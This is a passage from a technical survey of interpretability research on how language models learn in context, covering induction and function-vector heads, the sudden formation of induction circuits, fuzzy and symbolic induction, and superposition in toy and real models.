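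Yin and Steinhardt had largely been measuring something different from the 2022 researchers. When they used the 2022 measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, the pattern reversed. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads did more damage than ablating function-vector heads, although the gap shrank with scale.

In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on three models built to a 3-billion-parameter design. The first was a standard transformer. The second, a grown model, started training with four layers and reached 36 by repeatedly duplicating some of them. The third, a looped model, ran one block of eight layers twice on each pass. In all three, few-shot performance depended more on the function-vector heads than on the induction heads,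 while the reverse was true of the loss difference.

They also measured how much the ablations raised the loss at each position in the text. After the first few tokens, the increase was roughly constant for function-vector heads but kept growing for induction heads, as one would expect if longer texts offer more to copy. This helps explain why the two measures disagree. The 2022 score is the difference in loss between positions 50 and 500, so an increase that is about the same at both positions mostly cancels out. The score therefore understates the importance of function-vector heads.

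How much a model relies on each type also depends on how it was built. At the larger ablation fractions, removing induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the standard one. In the grown model, the 12 strongest induction heads all descended from four heads in the original four-layer network, and ten of the 12 came from two of those four. Duplicating layers had spread an early circuit through the network. Kapl and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

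These comparisons probably favour function-vector heads somewhat on few-shot accuracy. Researchers select function-vector heads for their causal effect on few-shot prompts, but select induction heads for where they attend in random text. When researchers ablate induction heads while sparing function-vector heads, they also spare any head that is strong as both. The tests show that large models can perform most few-shot tasks without their purely induction-like heads, but matching and copying may still matter inside the heads that play both roles.

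Some function-vector heads also start out as induction heads. In the Pythia models, a family with public training snapshots, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads first had high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the opposite direction. They conjecture that learning induction helps models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. Few-shot accuracy starts to improve when induction heads appear and then keeps rising, which would fit this conjecture. A direct test would be to suppress induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still form, but they leave this to future work.

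For transfer, these results mean that few-shot learning draws on both the prompt and what the model learned earlier. The copying circuit can reuse what the prompt already contains, such as an unfamiliar name, a recurring phrase or the layout of the examples. It cannot supply an antonym or a German word that is stored only in the model's weights. To do that, the model must identify the task and apply something it learned earlier, and function-vector heads appear to connect these two steps. These heads are shared across tasks, since those that Yin and Steinhardt found with one set of tasks also mattered for others.

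Some behaviour seems not to involve the induction circuit. *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) measured a gap related to the written forms of words, and ablating the induction circuit left that gap almost unchanged, at 1.009 times its original size.

### Why induction heads form suddenly

Singh and colleagues (2024) studied how induction heads form in synthetic tasks, and Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026) studied how they form during language model pretraining. Two theories from 2026 offer possible explanations, in even simpler settings, for why the heads appear so abruptly.

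Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, which are random sequences in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of transition probabilities, which the model had to infer from the sequence. Because the same state can have different successors, the model forms a statistical induction head, which attends to every position that followed an earlier occurrence of the current state and averages the states at those positions. If the current state is A, and B followed seven of its ten earlier occurrences, the head predicts B with a probability of about 0.7.

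Early in training, these models predict only from how often each state occurs. To do better, they need both heads of the induction circuit. Let δ be the strength of the first head's preference for the previous position and β the strength of the second head's matching. Each head is nearly useless without the other, so the main benefit is proportional to the product βδ. When both are 0.01, the product is 0.0001, so slightly strengthening either head barely improves the model's predictions.

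Gibson and colleagues found that two weak statistical biases get the process started. For instance, the next state is slightly more likely than chance to equal the one just before the current state, so attending to the previous position helps a little even without matching. Both strengths grow slowly until they are large enough for softmax to sharpen the attention, and then the loss falls steeply. For a model that trains only on the last prediction in each sequence of length N, the theory gives

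time until the induction head forms ∝ N / log N

Going from 256 to 1,024 states would make the wait about 3.2 times as long. Experiments confirmed this scaling. When the researchers removed the short-range bias from the data, δ also grew with the square of time instead of in proportion to it, as predicted. But the theory assumes a simple optimiser and a simple position encoding, and does not capture the effects of more sophisticated ones.

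The other theory, from *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), covers only the previous-token head. It describes which attention pattern the data favour, regardless of the optimiser. The two candidates are attending equally to the whole text and attending only to the previous position. With softmax attention, the favoured pattern switched abruptly at about 300 training sequences in their set-up, and the loss dropped at the same point. With linear attention, a simplified variant without softmax, the right pattern emerged gradually. Both theories attribute the abrupt change to softmax, but the first concerns training time and this one concerns the amount of data. Neither predicts when the phase change will occur in a real language model.

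Trained induction heads also do more than count exact matches. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, studied chains in which the next token depends on several previous ones, so exact matches are rare. Their models also used partial matches, with weights that grow exponentially with the number of matching tokens. If each matching token adds 2 to the attention score, an earlier context with two matching tokens gets a weight of e⁴, or about 55, while a context with one gets about 7 and a context with none gets 1.

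Attending to the marker at the start of the text also helps. This in effect adds a small equal count to every possible next token, so the model never rules out a continuation just because it has not appeared yet. Statisticians have long used both kinds of smoothing in simpler language models. Here they let an induction head learn from contexts that only partly resemble the current one.

### Copying from the context or recognising a known source

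A statistical induction head works on chains that the model never saw in training, but training does not always produce one. Gibson and colleagues varied the number of different chains in the training data. With fewer than about 94, the models memorised the transition tables, used the sequence to recognise which chain it came from, and looked up the answer. This needs less context than counting does, but it fails on new chains. Above that number, an induction head formed and the models generalised.

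The recognition circuit resembles the function-vector mechanism. The first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring states, the second attention layer averages these codes into one vector that identifies the chain, and the last MLP block combines this vector with the current state to make a prediction. When the researchers patched in the vector from a different chain, the model followed that chain's probabilities. Unlike an induction head, this circuit needs the MLP blocks, which earlier analyses of in-context learning had left out.

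Around the threshold, the outcome depended on which circuit formed first. The models needed about twice as many chains to generalise when Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of attention to the previous position, and about ten times as many when they sped up memorisation by giving the last MLP block the identity of the chain. Even when a model generalised, its induction head was not always permanent. The researchers extrapolated that with up to roughly 7,000 chains, a model that trains long enough memorises them and stops generalising. Above that number, it cannot store them all and keeps the induction head.

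However, recognition does not always require memorisation. In a simplified circuit without an induction head, the models also learned to handle new chains, provided that the training chains were diverse enough and the vector had room for about 100 numbers, one for each possible transition. The vector could then describe a chain instead of only identifying it. It is not known whether function vectors in large language models can describe new tasks in this way or mostly select among familiar ones.

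Kapl and colleagues found similar competition in models trained on images. Their models received eight labelled pictures of handwritten characters and had to label a ninth. When each character kept the same label throughout training, the models could either match the ninth picture to the examples or memorise the labels. Accuracy on new characters with new labels rose early and then declined as the models memorised. The grown and looped models kept more of this accuracy than a standard model of the same depth. When the labels changed in every sequence, memorising did not help, and all the models reached almost 100% accuracy.

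## From copying tokens to applying rules

An exact induction head can continue "Ms Zor" with "vex", but it is no help after a word that the prompt has not yet contained. When Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads supply most in-context learning in large models, they had a looser version of the circuit in mind, which they called "fuzzy" or nearest-neighbour induction. Where exact induction completes [A][B] … [A] → [B], fuzzy induction completes

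[A*][B*] … [A] → [B]

where A* resembles A, and B* resembles B, in some space of representations. If A and A* are the same word in two languages, and so are B and B*, the head can translate word by word. It finds something like the current word, attends to the word after it, and promotes something like that word. Olsson and colleagues expected the very same heads to do both the exact and the fuzzy version, as in their few examples, but conceded that they could not yet prove this mechanistically for induction heads in general.

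Unlike exact induction, fuzzy induction requires the weights to tolerate differences when matching and to convert B* into B, which a pure copying circuit would not do. Tolerating differences may require little beyond what exact matching already needs.

### How a small model learns to copy

Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) trained a transformer with two layers, one attention head per layer and no MLP blocks in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*. Each training sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 64 and contained a random segment of 10 to 19 tokens that occurred twice among random filler. Some tokens were much more common than others. They then tested the model on out-of-distribution inputs, which differ systematically from the training data. In these inputs, all tokens were equally common and the repeated segments were 25 tokens long.

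A model can reduce its training error by predicting common tokens, without learning to copy. At first the two-layer model did only this, and its error on the test sequences stayed high. Around step 2,000 it learned to copy, and both errors fell abruptly. A one-layer model never learned to copy, and after 20,000 steps its predicted probabilities still matched the token frequencies in the training data.

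Two measures of the weights jumped at the same time as the model learned to copy. An induction head scores position j by xᵢᵀ W xⱼ₋₁, where W is the combined matrix (QᵀK)₂ (OV)₁. Song and colleagues calculated

diagonal score = (mean of W's diagonal entries − mean of all its entries) / standard deviation of all its entries

This is high when W is roughly a multiple λ of the identity matrix plus noise. In that case

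score of j ≈ λ xᵢᵀ xⱼ₋₁

which is just the dot product of the two tokens' vectors, scaled up. Identical tokens match best, and tokens with similar vectors come next. So a circuit that has trained only on exact repeats can also match approximately. Suppose that an exact match would score 8, and that the vectors for "bear" and "BEAR" have a cosine similarity of 0.6. If the prompt contains no exact match and 50 unrelated positions score 0, the approximate match scores 4.8 and gets about 71% of the attention. This only helps if the vectors are similar in the respect that matters for the task.

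The other measure compares where the two heads write and read. The first-layer head writes mostly along a few directions of the residual stream, and the second-layer head reads mostly from a few. Song and colleagues took the ten strongest directions of each, as the columns of matrices V and U, and computed

subspace matching score = largest singular value of UᵀV

This score is the cosine of the angle between the best-aligned pair of directions, one from each subspace. It can be high by chance, since two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional stream would score about 0.7. But averaging over all ten directions, which gives a value closer to 0.4 for random subspaces, produced qualitatively similar results.

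Repetition in the training data was not enough to produce this circuit. When Song and colleagues drew the repeated segments from a fixed pool, the model needed more steps to generalise with 750 segments than with 1,000. With fewer than 740, it did not generalise within 20,000 steps, and with small pools it memorised the segments instead. Gibson and colleagues' models also memorised their Markov chains when there were too few.

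### A subspace that many heads share

Large models have many previous-token heads and many induction heads, spread over different layers. Song and colleagues suggest that these heads communicate through one small subspace of the residual stream. They call this the common bridge representation hypothesis. In the ideal case,

bridge subspace = span of (OV)ⱼ = span of (QᵀK)ₖᵀ

for every relevant earlier head j and later head k, where the span of a matrix is the set of vectors it can produce. If the hypothesis is right, whatever an earlier head writes into the bridge is available to all the later heads that read from it. A model could then match on a new kind of information without forming a new pair of heads for it.

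They tested this on ten language models, from GPT-2 to Gemma2-9B, using random segments that occurred three times in a row. In one experiment, they shuffled the QK matrices among the induction heads, which only slightly lowered the probability of the correct tokens. Replacing the same matrices with matrices from other heads chosen at random lowered it much more. The OV matrices of the previous-token heads were interchangeable in the same way.

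In another experiment, they estimated the bridge from the directions that the induction heads read most strongly, keeping 50 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions and about 5% of the dimensions in the other models. Then they edited the quarter of heads with the highest induction scores. Accuracy fell a little when these heads could read only from the bridge, and heavily when they could read from everything except the bridge.

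The heavy loss is partly to be expected, because removing the directions that induction heads read most strongly would disable them even if each head read different ones. The mild loss is better evidence that the heads share directions. Each head in GPT-2 can read from 64 dimensions, so the ten induction heads that Song and colleagues selected could have used up to 640 in total, but 50 were nearly enough.

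These experiments suggest that copying needs matching subspaces, but a match may not be sufficient. A match lets a later head read what an earlier one wrote, but what information passes between them, and what the later head does with it, depends on the rest of the circuit. Testing sufficiency would require creating the match in a model that lacked it, which Song and colleagues did not try. They also do not explain how the bridge forms in training.

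### A prompt with new labels

The clearest example of going beyond literal copying is a prompt that renames familiar categories. Song and colleagues give this one:

"baseball is $#, celery is !%, sheep is &*, volleyball is $#, lettuce is"

The correct continuation is "!%". The prompt contains this label but no earlier "lettuce", so the model has to find the label without an exact match.

Suppose that each label is a single token. At the last "is", an exact induction head finds four earlier copies of "is" and attends equally to the labels after them. Half of its attention goes to "$#", which is wrong. Fuzzy induction could get the right answer as follows:

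1. The embedding and the early layers give "celery" and "lettuce" vectors with a common component for plants. The model learned this in training.
2. Attention heads carry the plant component from "celery" to the position of "!%", and the components for sports and animals to the other labels. The rule that plants are "!%" now exists as a pairing of two pieces of information at one position.
3. Another head brings the plant component of "lettuce" to the final "is".
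4. An induction head uses both "is" and the plant component in its query. All four labels match on "is", but only "!%" matches on the category. If a shared category adds 5 to the score, "!%" gets about 98% of the attention given to the labels.
5. The head's OV circuit copies "!%".

On this account, the model infers the rule in step 2 and applies it in steps 4 and 5, and it never needs to represent the rule separately from the examples.

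Song and colleagues tested whether such prompts depend on induction heads, though they did not trace these steps inside a model. They set the attention of the 50 strongest induction heads to zero in models with roughly 7 to 11 billion parameters. With the ordinary labels "sport", "plant" and "animal", this made little difference. With symbols as labels, accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed 50 random heads. They found the same contrast in the IOI task when they replaced the two names with symbols. They suggest that the models can handle ordinary prompts using memorised facts, but also need induction heads when the labels are new.

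Ordinary text can depend on induction heads too. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the models solved step by step, removing 250 induction heads from Llama3-70B reduced accuracy from 89% to 51%. Removing random heads left it at 87%. Accuracy may fall because the model has to copy its intermediate results into later steps. The dependence varies a lot between models, though. Removing 100 induction heads did not change Llama3-70B's score, but it reduced the older Llama2-70B's score from 59% to 21%.

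Copying may not explain all of this damage. Yin and Steinhardt found that ablating induction heads has little effect on few-shot accuracy in larger models if the heads that also carry function vectors are left intact. Song and colleagues did not make this exception. Their results for ordinary labels agree with Yin and Steinhardt's, and the large effect on new labels makes sense if only the prompt can supply the label. But some of that effect could come from heads that both copy and carry function vectors.

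### Moving a trained circuit to new data

If the induction circuit is abstract, it should be possible to train it on one kind of data and use it on another. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, tried this with a task that leaves a model nothing to memorise. The context is a series of random vectors. The last vector, the query, correlates with just one of them, at a random position t₀:

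query = C × (vector at t₀) + noise

target = M × (vector at t₀ + 1) + a little noise

C sets the strength of the correlation, and M is a matrix that stays fixed throughout the task. The model must find the vector that resembles the query, then output a transformed copy of the vector that follows it. In the version Gonon and colleagues used for the transfer experiment, the correlation was about 0.83, so the match was already approximate.

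Two-layer transformers learned the task in one sharp drop in loss, and previous-token and induction heads formed at the same moment. One-layer transformers never solved it. The researchers then froze the attention and MLP blocks of a trained two-layer model, replaced its input and output layers, and trained the new layers on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. Each sequence contained two characters with random labels, followed by a query character that the model had to label. The test used 100 characters absent from training.

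The model with the frozen blocks reached 90% accuracy with a third of the computation that the same architecture needed when trained from scratch. It also reached 99%, which the model trained from scratch did not do within the budget, even though Gonon and colleagues used settings tuned for training from scratch.

This is direct evidence of transfer because the researchers controlled what the model had learned before. However, the query was an exact copy of one of the two labelled images, so the model did not have to recognise a character in different handwriting. Gonon and colleagues also compared their model with one trained from scratch, but not with a frozen network of random weights. That comparison would show how much the new input and output layers can do without a trained circuit.

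### Applying a function to new arguments

Omniglot still only requires a model to match and copy. In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) studied a task in which the prompt defines a function and the model has to apply it to new arguments. A prompt might state that A = red, B = blue and D = pink, and that "B S D" = "pink blue pink". The model then has to work out "A S B". The function S outputs the colour of the symbol on its right, then its left, then its right again, so the answer is "blue red blue".

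They trained a small transformer with two encoder layers, which process the prompt, and two decoder layers, which produce the answer. It got 94% of 2,000 new problems right. These contained new combinations of colours and functions, although some of the individual definitions could have occurred in training. Tang and colleagues traced the computation through the attention heads in three stages:

1. Unbind. In the definition of S, "pink" attends to D and picks up D's position, 3. "Blue" picks up position 1 from B. The function is now the list of positions 3, 1, 3.
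2. Rebind. In the question, A is at position 1 and B at position 3, so "red" picks up 1 and "blue" picks up 3.
3. Produce. For each position on the list, an output head attends to the colour that now carries it. It copies "blue", then "red", then "blue".

Like an induction head, the output head matches on one thing and copies another. But it matches on a symbol's position, so the tokens there can be anything. Tang and colleagues compare this to classical theories of symbolic reasoning, in which a role exists separately from whatever fills it.

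To test the explanation, the researchers swapped the position information of the two arguments at an early head. The output head's attention shifted to the other colour, as predicted, and random swaps had no such effect. But accuracy fell only from 94% to 76%, so the model usually still gave the original answer. Other heads do overlapping work, and removing any single head made little difference.

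The circuit generalises to new arguments but not to a new word order. When the researchers wrote "S A B" instead of "A S B", accuracy dropped to chance, because the model always treated the second symbol as the function. A larger version of the model, with longer outputs, developed a similar circuit. It is not yet known whether large language models contain such a circuit.

### Other explanations of abstract rules

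Some rules do not depend on similarity between tokens. Given "dax wug dax, pel mip pel, tor zim", the next word should be "tor", because each group follows the pattern ABA. The words are arbitrary, so looking earlier in the prompt for a word similar to "zim" does not help predict "tor".

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested Llama3-70B on such problems, using the patterns ABA and ABB, in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The model solved 95% of them, which they attribute to three types of attention head. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, represent each token by its role. For example, they mark the second "dax" as an A because it repeats the first word of its group. Symbolic induction heads continue the sequence of roles and predict that an A comes next. Retrieval heads then find the token that is the A of the current group,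 "tor", and raise its probability as the next token.

Yang and colleagues found these heads by patching activations between prompts in which the same token played different roles. Ablating the top heads of any one type quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero.

This could also be called fuzzy induction, with A* resembling A in a space of roles. But if any learned representation can serve as that space, the hypothesis rules out very little. The results here count against the more specific claim that the same heads do both literal copying and abstract induction. Across the model's heads, symbolic induction scores correlated at only 0.13 with ordinary induction scores but at 0.82 with function-vector scores. This suggests that function-vector heads carry out induction over roles, at least on this task. However, when Tang and colleagues tried to read the identity of the function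 from their small model's activations, they found no trace of function vectors. Models may well have more than one way to apply a rule from the prompt.

The roles in Llama3-70B are also not perfectly abstract. The symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads still carry some information about the particular tokens, which might explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others.

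In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained GPT-2-sized models from scratch on a similar task. The models developed symbol abstraction heads but neither of the other two types. Instead, they stored the two words of the unfinished group in a separate subspace for each role, and later layers rotated these subspaces to put the right word where the output layer reads. Llama3-70B and these models therefore infer the rule in similar ways but apply it differently.

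Li and Webb measured how far a model relied on roles by replacing the average activation for one rule with that for the other and counting how often the answer switched to match. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, this flip rate was 5% for models trained on two rules and 95% for models trained on ten, although both had learned the task. In another experiment, they gave each token the same role throughout training. The models still scored almost perfectly on similar data, but the flip rate fell from 98% to nearly zero. When the researchers then reversed the roles, models with the small vocabulary failed, while those with larger vocabularies still generalised. High accuracy on familiar data therefore did not show whether a model had learned the rule or a shortcut.

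Li and Webb also trained a network of only MLP layers, without attention, and its flip rate was 100% in all five runs. This result counts against the idea that abstract rules require attention heads to compose. But the network's inputs had only five tokens, always in the same arrangement, so it never had to search for a match. In Gaussian Match-and-Copy, where the match can be at any position, the models without attention did much worse. The best of them still had about five times the lowest achievable error after training for ten times as many steps as the transformers.

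## How superposition stores features and what it does to generalisation

Approximate matching, such as matching "lettuce" with "celery", depends on features that the two words share. A language model has to represent many such features, probably far more than its residual stream has dimensions. If every feature had a direction at right angles to all the others, GPT-2's 768-dimensional stream could hold only 768 features. Superposition avoids this limit by giving features overlapping directions. The overlap causes interference, which is the unwanted activation of one feature by another.

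### A toy model of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied this tradeoff in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training small networks to compress a list of features and then recover it. Each of the n features is 0 with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network turns the list x into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct x from them:

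h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a bias, a constant added to each output. Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction in which the network stores feature i. Training minimises

L = sum over all inputs and features of Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ stands for how much a feature would help a real network with its task. The reconstruction of a single feature is

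x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + sum over j ≠ i of (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ)

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference.

Without the ReLU, every overlap adds to the error, whether positive or negative. The network then does best by representing only the m most important features, one in each of its m dimensions. The ReLU makes negative interference harmless when only one feature is present, because it cuts negative outputs to zero. A negative bias can push small positive interference below zero, so that the ReLU removes it too. Sparsity matters because sparse features rarely occur together.

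With 20 features, five dimensions and no sparsity, a trained network stored the five most important features and ignored the others. As the features became sparser, it began to store extra ones in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, starting with the less important features. At high sparsity, it stored all the features in superposition.

### Dropping a feature or sharing a dimension

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The network can store only the first feature (W = [1, 0]), only the second (W = [0, 1]), or both in opposite directions (W = [1, −1]). *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a version in which each feature is present (1) with probability p and otherwise absent (0). If the network stores both, h = x₁ − x₂, so a positive h means the first feature is present and a negative h means the second is. This fails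 only when both are present, because h is then 0, the same as when neither is present.

If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I, the average errors are

dropping the second feature = I × p

dropping the first feature = p

sharing the dimension = (1 + I) × p²

For features that are present in 10% of inputs, this gives:

| Importance of the second feature | Drop the second | Drop the first | Share |
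|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **0.01** | 0.1 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | **0.02** |
| 10 | 1 | **0.1** | 0.11 |

The best choice changes abruptly where two of these losses are equal. For example, with an importance of 0.1, the network should drop the second feature if p is above 1/11 and share the dimension if p is below it. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change. They trained ten networks for each combination of sparsity and importance and found the same sharp boundaries between the three outcomes. A feature that the network drops cannot support transfer, even if it would be useful on new inputs.

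With more features and dimensions, the directions form regular shapes. To study them, the group measured what share of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / sum over all j of (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. A feature with its own dimension scores 1, and one in an opposite pair scores 1/2. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at a few fractions, including 3/4 for tetrahedrons, 2/3 for triangles and 2/5 for pentagons. Many of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, which asks how points that repel each other spread out on a sphere. The network puts separate shapes at right angles to each other, so features interfere only within their own shape. Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that this tidy geometry was partly peculiar to the toy model.

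### Five features in two dimensions

A network with two dimensions for five features of different importance stored only the two most important when all features were always present. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon.

In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the others 144 degrees apart. For vectors of length 1, the overlaps are

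cos 72° = 0.31 and cos 144° = −0.81

Suppose only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1. Before the ReLU, the five outputs are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU sets the two negative values to 0, but each neighbour of feature 1 still has an output of 0.31. A bias of −0.31 would remove these too, but it would also reduce feature 1 to 0.69. Longer vectors can compensate for this. With a length of 1.20 and a bias of −0.45, the output is 1 for feature 1 and 0 for the other four.

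This bias is ideal only for features at full strength. A feature with a value of 0.5 is reconstructed as 0.28, and one below 0.31 becomes zero. The trained networks therefore learned a slightly negative bias, which lets through some interference but reconstructs weak features better.

Two features at once cause more serious errors. With the same length and bias, the outputs are:

| Features present | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
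|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two neighbouring features reinforce each other, so the network overestimates both. Features 1 and 3 largely cancel out, and the network outputs feature 2, which is absent from the input. Changing the bias would not help, because the vectors for features 1 and 3 add up to 0.62 times the vector for feature 2. The compressed input is therefore identical to one that contains only feature 2 at a strength of 0.62, and no later computation can distinguish the two.

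At 90% sparsity, two or more of the five features are present in only about 8% of inputs, compared with 26% at 80% sparsity. This is why a pentagon can be worthwhile at 90% sparsity but not at 80%.

Which features cancel out depends on the training data. Elhage and colleagues found that networks put features that often occur together at right angles if there is room, and otherwise in similar directions. Features that never occur together tend to have opposing directions. The errors therefore fall mostly on combinations that were rare in training. This works well on similar data, but an out-of-distribution input may contain those combinations. Two features that the network learned in training could then cancel out when they appear together.

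### Compositional codes and superposition

Storing many features is not enough for a network to handle new combinations of them. In *Distributed Representations*, an informal note, Olah (2023) distinguishes superposition from composition, in which separate properties have their own directions and combine freely. Olah argues that composition helps networks generalise to new cases, while superposition lets them store more features than they have neurons. People often credit both benefits to "distributed representations", but Olah argues that composition and superposition compete for the same space.

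The note uses coloured shapes, an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, with neurons that are either on or off. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes, which makes 16 combinations:

| Code | Neurons | Neurons that are on for a green square |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | one that responds only to green squares |
| Compositional | 8 | "green" and "square" |
| Dense (maximal superposition) | 4 | an arbitrary pattern, such as 1100 |

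Suppose a neuron in the next layer learns to respond to green things by training on green circles, squares and triangles. The network then receives its first green star. Under the local code, the neuron for green stars was never on during training, so the next layer has not learned to respond to it. Under the compositional code, the star turns on the same "green" neuron as the other green shapes, so the next-layer neuron responds to the star too.

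Under the dense code, a linear readout (a weighted sum of the neurons compared with a threshold) may fail to detect green even in familiar shapes. Suppose a green square is 1100, a green circle 0011, a red square 1010 and a red circle 0101. The two green patterns add up to 1111, and so do the two red ones. Any weighted sum therefore gives the green pair and the red pair the same total, so it cannot put both green shapes above a threshold and both red shapes below it. A nonlinear readout could learn the four patterns separately, but this would not help it recognise green in a star.

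The same arithmetic limits the compositional code. A black circle and a white triangle together turn on the same neurons as a black triangle and a white circle, so a linear readout cannot select the first pair without the second. With the local code, a linear readout can select any set of coloured shapes. The compositional code represents "black" the same way whatever the shape, which helps it generalise but also makes it handle exceptions badly.

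Researchers often test for a feature such as "red" by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on a network's activations. Olah points out that this would succeed even on the local code, which has no feature for red, because the probe can add up the neurons for all the red shapes. Testing the probe on combinations of colour and shape that it had not trained on would distinguish the local code from one that has a feature for red.

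Composition and superposition compete because m neurons that are each on or off have only 2ᵐ patterns. If n features can combine freely, they need 2ⁿ patterns, so n can be at most m. If exactly one feature is present at a time, each pattern can represent a different feature. Ten neurons have 1,024 patterns, which is enough for ten features in any combination, 44 features if at most two are ever present at once, or 1,023 if at most one is. These are upper limits from counting alone, and reading the features back may require more neurons.

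Since most features are sparse, networks can mix the two strategies. In another of Thorpe's codes, colours share one group of neurons and shapes share another. Green might activate neurons A and B, and square might activate D and E. The colours are in superposition with one another, and so are the shapes, but any colour can still combine with any shape, so a readout for green would work on a new green shape. A network that uses superposition can therefore still generalise to new combinations, provided that it stores colour and shape as separate features.

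### From stored examples to stored features

A network might also store whole examples in superposition. Memorisation is an ideal case for superposition because two training examples never occur at the same time, so they cannot interfere with each other. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* by training the same toy model on limited numbers of examples instead of the unlimited data used in the earlier experiments. Each example contained about ten of 10,000 equally important features, and the network had to compress it into two numbers.

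With few training examples, the compressed vectors h for those examples formed a regular polygon with one example at each corner, while the columns of W looked disordered. The network had given each example its own direction, as it had done with features before. By the measure used for features, each of T examples got 2/T of a dimension.

With many examples, the network instead arranged five features in a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995. Every network trained for 50,000 steps, so the change came from the amount of data, not longer training.

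In between, the vectors formed no clear pattern, and the error on new examples rose before it fell. This is double descent, in which more data or a larger model temporarily hurts performance. Every input was scaled to length 1, so a network that always outputs zeros has an error of 1. The error on new examples peaked at about 1.01, slightly worse than outputting zeros. Varying both the number of examples and the number of dimensions showed that double descent also occurs outside the two-dimensional case.

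Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, replicated the main result, but his networks began to store features at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000, and the error in between rose as high as 5,000. Nobody found the reason for these differences. Marius Hobbhahn also found double descent with a tenth as many features, lower sparsity and other changes to the set-up.

Jermyn then tested two explanations for when networks switch to storing features. One was that examples no longer fit, because weight decay, a penalty on large weights, limits how long the vectors can be. Stronger weight decay should then cause an earlier switch, but it made no difference. The other was that each feature has to occur several times in different combinations before training can separate it from the features around it. The switch should then depend on

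expected occurrences of each feature = T × (1 − S)

Networks trained at very different sparsities switched at about the same value, roughly ten occurrences per feature. The values matched less closely with more dimensions, so this may not be the whole explanation.

These results suggest that a network can reuse what it learned about a feature in new combinations once it has stored that feature separately. Each new input in this task is a new combination of old features. A network that has stored only whole examples has no direction for any of those features, so it has nothing to reuse. The figure of ten occurrences comes from this toy model, but the distinction between repetition and variety probably matters more widely. If two features always appear together, the network cannot learn that they are separate by seeing the same examples more often. Too little variety also led the copying and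 Markov-chain models to memorise.

A network can store examples and features at the same time. When Jermyn repeated one example five times in a set of 30,000, the network stored that example alongside four features and dropped the fifth feature. So a repeated example can take space from a feature that would have helped on new inputs.

This kind of generalisation can also be limited. In the toy task, storing features made transfer possible for the five in the pentagon, but these account for only about 0.05% of the average input's squared length. The network still could not reconstruct the rest of a new input.

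### Superposition in real language models

Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, according to Barez and colleagues. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated properties, can arise without superposition, although the usual argument for superposition starts from them. If a network stores two features in directions at right angles to each other, each rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, each neuron responds to both features even though the features do not interfere. Shi and colleagues also describe experiments by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which chance at the start of training assigned several features to one neuron, even though the network had room for all of them.

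The clearest measurements come from the unembedding matrix, which produces a language model's logits. It has one direction for each of more than 50,000 tokens, in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) examined this matrix in four families of models in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. They found that the average squared overlap was roughly 1/m, as theory predicts for directions that spread out as evenly as possible, so doubling the width halves it. If interference limits prediction, the part of the loss that depends on width should shrink at the same rate:

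loss = C / mᵃ + constant, with a = 1

The fitted exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 supports the theory, but the analysis treats tokens as the features and does not cover the middle layers, where a model would represent more abstract properties.

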